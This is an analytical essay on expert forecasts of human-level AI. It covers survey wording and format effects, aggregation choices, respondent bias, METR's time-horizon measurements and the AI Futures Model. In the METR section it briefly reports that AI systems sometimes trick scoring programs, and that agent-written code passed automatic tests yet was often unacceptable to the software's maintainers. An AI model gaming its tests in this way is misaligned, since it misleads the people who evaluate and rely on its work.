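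Sceptics may also refuse to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, who spoke at one of those conferences, declined to complete "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom tested for this problem by pressing 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors. Only three then answered. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference gave a later date than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the matter, especially as the other 25 people still refused.

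### Shares of human work

In *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked when AI could do a given share of "human tasks" at least as well as a typical human, instead of asking about a single threshold. They defined human tasks as all the tasks that people are currently paid to do. In some versions of the question, many specialised systems could divide the tasks between them, while in others one broadly capable system had to do them all. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees of two large conferences on machine learning and AI, ICML and IJCAI, and of a smaller one on human-level AI. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 164 (40%) completed the survey.

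| Share of tasks | Systems | Years to 10% chance | Years to 50% chance | Years to 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Specialised | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Specialised | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | One broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Specialised | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | One broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

For specialised systems, raising the share from 90% to 99% doubled the median wait, from 25 years to 50. The choice between "most", "almost all" and "every" in a definition can therefore change the date by decades. Requiring a single system instead of specialised ones added seven and a half years at the 90% level and nothing at the 99% level.

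Attendees of the human-level AI conference also gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than attendees of other conferences in all five scenarios, even after Gruetzemacher and colleagues controlled for job, region and gender.

They asked respondents about computing power but did not ask them to choose between methods. About half (51%) thought that unlimited computing power for all researchers would at least double the rate of progress. This contrasts sharply with the AGI-09 participants' doubts about money, although the questions and the people also differed. The respondents were less successful at predicting the supply of computing power. OpenAI had found that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, or growing about elevenfold a year. The pooled forecast gave this trend more than a 75% chance of lasting another ten years. But the figures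 Crox compiled for 2020 to 2025 imply growth of only about 3.6-fold a year, excluding gains from better algorithms.

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019. They contacted all 2,652 people who had published at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, another leading conference, and about 20% replied. Dropping incomplete or inconsistent answers left 296 responses. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task". The pooled 50% year was 2060. A table by AI Impacts gives 2039, 2059 and 2119 for the 10%, 50% and 90% years.

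Zhang and colleagues also went back to people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey and asked them the original, stricter HLMI question again. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. If the change was real, these researchers moved the date 14 years later over three years, even as language models were beginning to improve quickly.

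### Asking how far a subfield has come

All these surveys ask people to date an event that nobody has experience of dating. The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, suggested asking about something they do know. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, asks people with at least twenty years in a subfield of AI what share of the distance to human-level ability it covered in that time. If a subfield covers a share f in t years and continues at the same rate, the remaining wait is

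t/f − t years.

For 5% in twenty years this is 380 years, and for 10% it is 180.

In 2012 Hanson estimated progress toward human level in his own area, the use of probability in AI, at 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. Colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates. Over the next five years he asked other experts the same question. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level twenty years earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates the answers to a median of 372 years from 2020.

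These answers are hard to reconcile with direct forecasts from the same period. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) pointed out that experts were predicting human-level AI in 30 or 40 years while reporting that most subfields had come only 5–10% of the way there in twenty years. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have happened to draw on slow subfields or on researchers who were hard to impress.

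A more basic objection is that progress need not be linear. If a subfield covers 5% of the distance in twenty years and its rate of progress doubles every decade, it will cover the remaining 95% in about 39 years, not the 380 that a linear extrapolation gives. Of the nine experts in Hanson's sample who commented on the rate of progress, four said it was speeding up, three that it was steady and two that it was slowing down.

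AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, and 67% of them said progress in their area was accelerating. Linear extrapolation of their answers gives a median wait of only 36 years from 2020. The wait was 24 years for people with less than ten years in their area, but 142 years for the eight people with at least twenty. We would expect this gap if most of the progress was recent, because newcomers would have seen only the fast years. Which group gives the better forecast depends on whether progress stays fast.

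A new method can also speed up many subfields at once, as neural networks did for vision, speech and translation. Cardie's estimate of 20% for language implied another 80 years at the same rate, but language models were writing fluent prose within ten years of her answer. Her estimate of past progress may have been accurate, but the extrapolation failed because the method changed.

### Comparing the dates

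The table shows each survey's wording and its 50% year. For the first two polls, which did not ask for probabilities, it shows the middle answer instead.

| Survey | What machines must do | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Show "intelligence at adult human level" | 2022 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Pass a Turing test | 2040 |
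| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Do 90% of paid tasks as well as a typical human, using specialised systems | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Do 99% of paid tasks as well as a typical human, using one system | 2068 |
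| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, repeat respondents | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2076 |

Almost every pair of rows in the table differs in at least two ways besides wording, so the table does not isolate the effect of wording. The 50% year was at least 16 years earlier at AGI-09 than at AI@50. The bar was lower at AGI-09, but the participants were also mostly people who had chosen to work on AGI, and three years had passed. Even if the same people had answered both questions on the same day, the difference would not have been a framing effect, because a machine could pass a Turing test without simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

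The 2018 and 2019 surveys are a closer match. Both asked about roughly 90% of paid work, allowed that work to be split among several machines, and recruited people from the same ICML conference, yet their dates are 17 years apart. The 2019 standard was slightly stricter, and the 2018 sample included the more optimistic attendees of the human-level AI conference, but the format of the question may account for most of the gap. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues always gave a probability and asked for the year it would be reached. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked some people the same way and asked others for the probability by a given year. The first format produced waits 57% shorter. If their pooled wait of 41 years is the geometric mean of the waits from the two formats, the first format alone would have given about 27 years, or 2046.

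That 57% is the only figure here that comes close to measuring a framing effect, because both formats covered the same event and went to the same population at about the same time. The repeat respondents in 2019 instead show how a group's answers to an unchanged question moved in three years. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to randomly assign different versions of a question within one survey, as AI Impacts has done since 2016.

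## The AI Impacts surveys and their experiments on wording

In its surveys, AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one version of a question, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the questions rather than the respondents. This makes the four rounds since 2016 the best controlled evidence on how wording affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

### Four rounds of almost identical questions

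In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it widened the list to six venues and got almost four times as many responses. Portfolio gives the figures for the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Of the 19,874 people invited, 2,052 replied. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

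| Round | Venues | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | about 17% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% |

The questions have hardly changed between rounds, so a change in the dates reflects a change in what researchers think or in which researchers replied. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the added venues don't explain why the dates were earlier that year.

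To keep the survey short, AI Impacts shows each person only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

### Every task or every occupation

The HLMI question asks when machines will be able to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people, and the FAOL question asks the same about "all occupations". Both concern feasibility, not adoption. These are the pooled 50% years:

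| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2022, AI Impacts reported a forecast of 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved the forecast to 2060, but Portfolio still gives 2059.

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier. In the 2024 round, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by about three times as much.

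In *AI Impacts Survey*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected people to have machines that could do everything better and leave them unused for several generations. No respondent has to believe this, because each gave only one of the two dates. Leaving the machines unused would not delay FAOL anyway, since FAOL only requires that they could be built.

Another question in the 2023 survey somewhat supports the earlier date. Like Hanson, AI Impacts asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. But machines can't do everything until the slowest area reaches human level, so the median area is a weak guide to either date.

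### Why the two dates differ

Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the FAOL group simply contained more cautious people. The gap is also not a product of the statistics, because it is already present in the raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulates. Nor does it depend on whether people gave years or probabilities:

| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
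| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The groups differ most about the near future. The median time until a 10% chance is eight times as long for FAOL as for HLMI, while the median time until a 90% chance is only twice as long.

One possible cause is an instruction that AI Impacts gave only to the HLMI group, to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People who were dating FAOL could allow for a war or an economic collapse, which would make their dates later. To explain the whole gap, though, they would have to think such a disruption very likely. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 12.3% chance. If the two events are the same and disruption is the only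 reason for the difference, the chance of a disruption that prevents arrival within 20 years must be at least

1 − 12.3/34.7 ≈ 65%.

The same calculation for ten years gives 67%. It is hard to believe that AI researchers in 2023 thought a disruption on that scale was more likely than not by 2033. The instruction may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they picture occupations but not when they picture tasks. If so, slow progress in robotics would delay only FAOL. However, AI Impacts also asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and sport (39). If respondents had seen physical work as the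 main obstacle, we would expect plumbers and builders near the top of the list. They may have named the jobs they knew best, but other respondents' answers about individual tasks show a similar pattern. The pooled 2023 forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to wire a new house within 17 years, prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22, and solve a famous open mathematical problem within 27.

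The last of these dates is three years later than the date for HLMI, which is supposed to cover every task. This isn't quite a contradiction, because machines could be better than mathematicians at working on such problems without solving one. But the gap suggests that people asked about "every task" do not think about which task is hardest.

Before estimating when FAOL would arrive, the FAOL group estimated when truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers would be automated. They then named a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too, so they had a specific obstacle in mind when they reached the FAOL question. This seems the most promising explanation for the gap, but we can't use the existing answers to separate the effect of these earlier questions from the effect of the word "occupation", because everyone who estimated a date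 for FAOL had answered them first.

Grace and colleagues think some respondents may also have taken FAOL to require adoption, despite the instruction. They base this on AI Impacts' tests of the questions, in which people thought aloud as they answered. The mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it themselves. Somebody who reads the question this way may be giving a sensible date for adoption instead.

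An experiment with eight versions of the question could separate most of these causes. Half the respondents would estimate when all tasks will be automated, and the other half when all occupations will be. Within each half, AI Impacts would randomly vary whether the question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted, and whether respondents answered the questions about particular jobs first. With 1,580 respondents, as in 2024, each version would get almost 200 answers, not far below the 250 or so that AI Impacts collected for each task in 2023.

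AI Impacts could check whether respondents misread FAOL as including adoption by also asking when employers will actually have automated every occupation. Respondents who misread it would give roughly the same date for both. AI Impacts could then show some respondents the HLMI and FAOL definitions side by side. If they still put FAOL decades after HLMI, they presumably see a real difference between the two, and AI Impacts could ask them what it is.

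### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts also varies how respondents express their forecasts. Half receive fixed probabilities and say how many years it will be until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half receive fixed years and give the probability that the event will have happened by each. For HLMI, the fixed years are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Each person uses the same format throughout the survey.

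In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts were later when respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities than when they were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. In 2023, the forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040 with fixed probabilities, a wait of 17 years, and 2057 with fixed years, a wait of 34.

That difference is larger than the 13-year change in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. But it doesn't explain the change, because AI Impacts combined both formats in both surveys. Even the 34-year wait in 2023 was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022.

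Suppose an invented respondent, Dana, gives the median answer to every HLMI question in the 2023 survey. With fixed probabilities, she says that HLMI will have a 10% chance of existing in 5 years, a 50% chance in 20 and a 90% chance in 50. If her probability rises steadily between those points, we can work out what she ought to say when AI Impacts gives her fixed years instead:

| Years ahead | Probability implied by her first answers | Probability she gives with fixed years |
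|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 77% | 50% |

Dana's 50% year is 2043 in one format and 2063 in the other. Each real respondent saw only one format, so none contradicted themselves like this. But AI Impacts assigned the formats at random to large groups, whose beliefs should have been about the same on average.

The effect is also large for an ordinary job. Among respondents given years and asked for probabilities, the median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those given probabilities and asked for years, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

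Nobody knows exactly why this happens. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% implies that there is such a year, which may discourage people from expressing serious doubt. Some respondents typed enormous numbers, perhaps to get around this, so the mean wait for a 90% chance of FAOL was about a million years. When the question gives fixed years instead, people may assign a low probability to ten years ahead simply because ten years feels soon.

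The format of a question can change answers far more when the event is very unlikely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which some people saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". This group put the chance of human extinction almost a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. Katja Grace, who wrote the FAQ, cautions that as far as she knows researchers have seen this effect only once.

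Grace and colleagues do not know which format gives more accurate dates, so they give the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups, which separately gave 2040 and 2057. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, so their date of 2040, for a looser definition of HLMI, might have been considerably later in the other format.

### From three answers to one curve

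AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of the answers but will usually miss the third. AI Impacts picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, measured in probability.

Adamczewski found that this method sometimes fits two of the three points well and the third poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The error is only about ten percentage points, but it reduces the chance that the event takes longer than 150 years from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski tried a different measure of error, then curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined result much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

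The way the curves are combined matters much more. AI Impacts takes the mean probability for each year, whereas Adamczewski prefers the median. Five invented respondents show the difference:

| Respondent | Chance of FAOL by 2060 | Chance of FAOL by 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% |
| B | 2% | 60% |
| C | 5% | 95% |
| D | 60% | 99% |
| E | 95% | 100% |
| **Mean** | **32%** | **72%** |
| **Median** | **5%** | **95%** |

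The mean is higher than the median in 2060 because D and E expect FAOL early, and lower in 2150 because A still doubts it. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, which makes the group look more certain about when FAOL will arrive.

The real FAOL answers are similarly divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another near 100%, so a combined probability of 50% for those years represents almost no one's view.

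This division also makes the 50% year for FAOL unstable. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 data, the FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (slightly earlier than the published 2116) and 80% in 2843. Between 2110 and 2843, it rises by an average of one percentage point every 24 years. A small change in the average probability can therefore move the 50% year by decades. The shift from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then back to 2116 in 2023, may reflect modest changes of opinion.

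Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, this method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. He could not apply the method directly because it breaks down when somebody is completely certain, and many of the fitted curves come too close to 0% or 100%. He estimated informally that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same result as this method would if probabilities below 10% were raised to 10% and those above 90% were lowered to 90%. AI Impacts' averages therefore make little distinction between people who think early arrival is unlikely and people who think it is almost impossible.

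Respondents are less sharply divided over HLMI, but they still disagree widely. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that for nearly any combination of year and probability, at least one respondent roughly agreed with it. Researchers seem only partly aware of this disagreement. In 2023, 44% thought they did not disagree much with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot. Grace concludes that individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group's combined forecast could still be good.

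### A range instead of a single year

Adamczewski thinks a single 50% year is a poor summary of the results. He prefers to say that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103, which leaves a 40% chance that full automation becomes feasible outside that range. He also recommends showing how much experts disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

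His range combines the HLMI and FAOL answers, which AI Impacts reports separately. The combined 50% year is 2073, 26 years later than the published HLMI date and 43 years earlier than the FAOL date.

Adamczewski's practical reason for combining the HLMI and FAOL answers is that articles citing the survey often leave out the FAOL date. Among the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts had acknowledged a similar bias in its own announcement of the previous round, reposted as *2022 ai expert survey results*, which described the headline date as "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers. Adamczewski also points out that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers. If a framing effect were a good reason to report answers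 separately, AI Impacts would have to separate those too.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats 2047 as the experts' date, but 2073 is a sensible compromise only if both questions describe the same event and neither wording is better. It is too late if many FAOL respondents were predicting when AI would be adopted, and too early if HLMI respondents did not think about the hardest tasks. Adamczewski also chose to weight the two groups equally by resampling the FAOL answers. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so without that step the combined date would have been closer to the HLMI date.

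The range also looks more precise than it should. AI Impacts' method puts the 20% and 80% years for HLMI alone at 2031 and 2110, which are 79 years apart. Adamczewski's are only 55 years apart, even though he added a group with very different views, mainly because he uses the median, which always produces a narrower range than the mean on these data. He says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

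### Who replied

Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 replied, and 10% in 2024. If people who expect human-level AI soon are more willing to take part, the published dates will be too early. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. About 40% of its respondents had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reasoned that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be only about 20%.

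Both were discussing risk, but similar arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose half of the replies came from enthusiasts who gave HLMI a 70% chance of arriving by 2047, and half from other researchers who gave it 30%. The average is 50%, as AI Impacts reported. If the enthusiasts were three times as likely to reply, they make up only a quarter of the field, and the true average is

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%.

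The published curve takes 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%, so a ten-point correction would probably make the date about 20 years later at most. Even a bias this strong would therefore shift the date about as much as the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities does, and much less than the choice between HLMI and FAOL does.

AI Impacts has tried to limit the bias by writing to every author it can find, sending reminders and offering payment, recently $50. In 2023 about 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, which means few can have quit because they disliked the questions. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This protects the answers about extinction better than the dates, because people with strong views about the pace of AI could still tell that the survey was relevant to them.

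AI Impacts also argues that its response rate is normal. Surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get about 10%, and a recent survey of AI researchers that recruited people in a similar way got 4%. The sample can still be biased even if the response rate is normal, so comparing people who replied with people who didn't is more informative. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who replied expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for this would make the date slightly earlier. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, but they were only around a tenth of the people invited, so this can't have changed the results much.

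Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too. According to Portfolio, the survey team says this is because these companies publish less and less at the six venues from which it draws its invitations. Portfolio also cites a separate panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median expert expects much less progress than the companies' leaders do. If the companies' researchers agree with their leaders, including more of them would make the dates earlier. These researchers know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but many also have a financial interest in rapid progress, so an earlier date would not necessarily be more accurate. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so the 2042 date doesn't reflect anything that happened in AI after 2024.

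## Forecasts from measurements of current systems

METR, the organisation Cotra joined, can measure a new AI system's capabilities in a few weeks. Forecasts based on these measurements can therefore be much more up to date than surveys, but they depend more on the method used. The measurements cover only language-model agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.

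### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI test scores are hard to extrapolate. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI systems soon get nearly full marks on a test, researchers replace it with a harder one, and nobody can compare the two sets of scores. METR addressed this by putting all tasks on one scale, the time a person takes to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing.

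The shortest tasks are single steps in a software developer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest take many hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays contractors with about five years of relevant experience to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. The contractors are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

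METR then runs each AI system on every task six times and checks for cases where it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

When t equals h, this is one half. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on the curve for that model, using METR's original set of tasks: a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Together they imply that b is about 0.58, which gives the rest of the curve:

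| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a system with a five-hour horizon sometimes completes tasks that take a person a week and often fails at tasks that take an hour. Its chance of success on five-hour tasks is even on average, but varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

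### From a doubling time to a date

METR's 2025 paper found that the longest horizon of any available model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. To turn this into a date, a forecaster chooses the horizon that she thinks human-level work requires and counts the doublings needed to reach it. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours today and the requirement is one working year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings is

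log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7.

Seven doublings take about 28 months at four months each, or about 49 months at seven months each. Starting from May 2026, they would end in September 2028 or June 2030.

The forecaster can also demand more reliability. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so if that ratio holds, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. It then needs more than three extra doublings:

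| Required horizon | Doublings | Months at 4 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| One working year, 50% success | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| Three working years, 50% success | 8.6 | 34 | 60 |
| One working year, 80% success | 10.4 | 42 | 73 |

Raising the requirement from one year to three adds only 6 to 11 months to the wait. Raising the required reliability adds 14 to 24 months. In every row, the slower doubling time makes the wait about 75% longer.

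The doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. With the new set, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed, but GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. Over seven doublings, the new rate brings the date forward by about 140 days. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

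Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI ability it tested. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This supports using a faster rate than the seven-month average, but one change in how companies train models doesn't guarantee that the faster rate will last.

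The rate could also fall if companies increase their computing power more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that OpenAI's research computing and the horizons of its models had grown at nearly the same rate since 2018. In the paper's model, the horizon grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, a four-month doubling time would become eight months, and the 28-month wait would become 56 months.

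### The limits of the task suite

AI systems are now nearly too capable for METR's tasks to measure. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had not yet published time horizons for some other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

METR can measure a long horizon only with long tasks that the system sometimes fails, and it has few of them. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon on the new tasks was 320 minutes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is 1.2 doublings above the central estimate, or about five months of progress at the faster rate.

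The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Real work often involves other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result. In one project listed in METR's *Notes*, AI agents wrote solutions to a standard set of programming problems that passed the automatic tests, but about half of these solutions were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

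### The AI Futures Model

A steady doubling time also ignores the effect of AI on AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to include it. The model forecasts two milestones inside a leading AI company before it gets to general ability:

- An **Automated Coder (AC)** is an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
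- A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** can automate the rest of AI research too. It needs "research taste", or good judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from them, at the level of the best human researcher.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its training compute and also finds a way to get the same results with a third of the computation, its effective compute grows sixfold. The original version of the model then works as follows:

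1. It relates METR's time horizon to effective compute, and extends the relationship to the horizon the forecaster thinks an AC would have. This gives the effective compute that an AC requires.
2. It projects effective compute from the expected growth in chips, researchers and AI assistance. As AI takes over more coding, researchers can set up experiments faster and improve the software sooner. They still need computing power to run the experiments, which limits the gain.
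3. Once an AC exists, the model projects how quickly AI's research taste improves, and so when a SAR arrives.
4. After that, AI does all the research on its own successors. In some simulations it far surpasses people within months. In others its progress fizzles out until companies add more computing power.

The team's members have data for some of the model's inputs and rely on intuition for the others. The most controversial input describes whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. They argue that it should be, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a steady exponential never gets there. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon becomes infinite after

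4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

If each doubling takes 10% more time instead, seven of them take 38 months.

In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised an earlier version of this curve, which the team had used for AI 2027, its scenario of very rapid progress. He objected that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of AI's starting capability. The example above has the same problem. If the horizon today were one minute instead of 16 hours, AI would reach a 2,000-hour horizon only about a year later. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

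The team still prefers a curve that speeds up, but people who disagree can choose a steady exponential in the new model. The historical record doesn't favour the team's choice. In 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fit the data much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. However, that comparison covers horizons up to about an hour, and the disagreement is about horizons of months or years.

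In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that this choice alone could move the forecast for the AC from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the right value. His own model has 8 inputs instead of 33 and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032.

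### Coding speed-up and revenue

By August 2026 the model's creators had similar doubts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know what time horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A system could complete very long self-contained tasks but still be unable to do everything a company needs from its engineers, who maintain huge programs, set priorities and work with one another. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an AC requires.

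Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. In a simplified version of the method, the wait is

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

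which puts the AC in May 2028.

An uplift of 20 is easier to connect with full automation of coding than a horizon of 2,000 hours, but today's uplift is hard to measure. In a study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025, METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later round (METR, 2026), AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who returned from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. These savings correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. METR thinks the true figures are higher, because developers who found AI very useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, but METR has found such self-reports quite unreliable.

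If we keep Kokotajlo's other estimates, his method gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Arrival of the AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's lowest estimate | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's central estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

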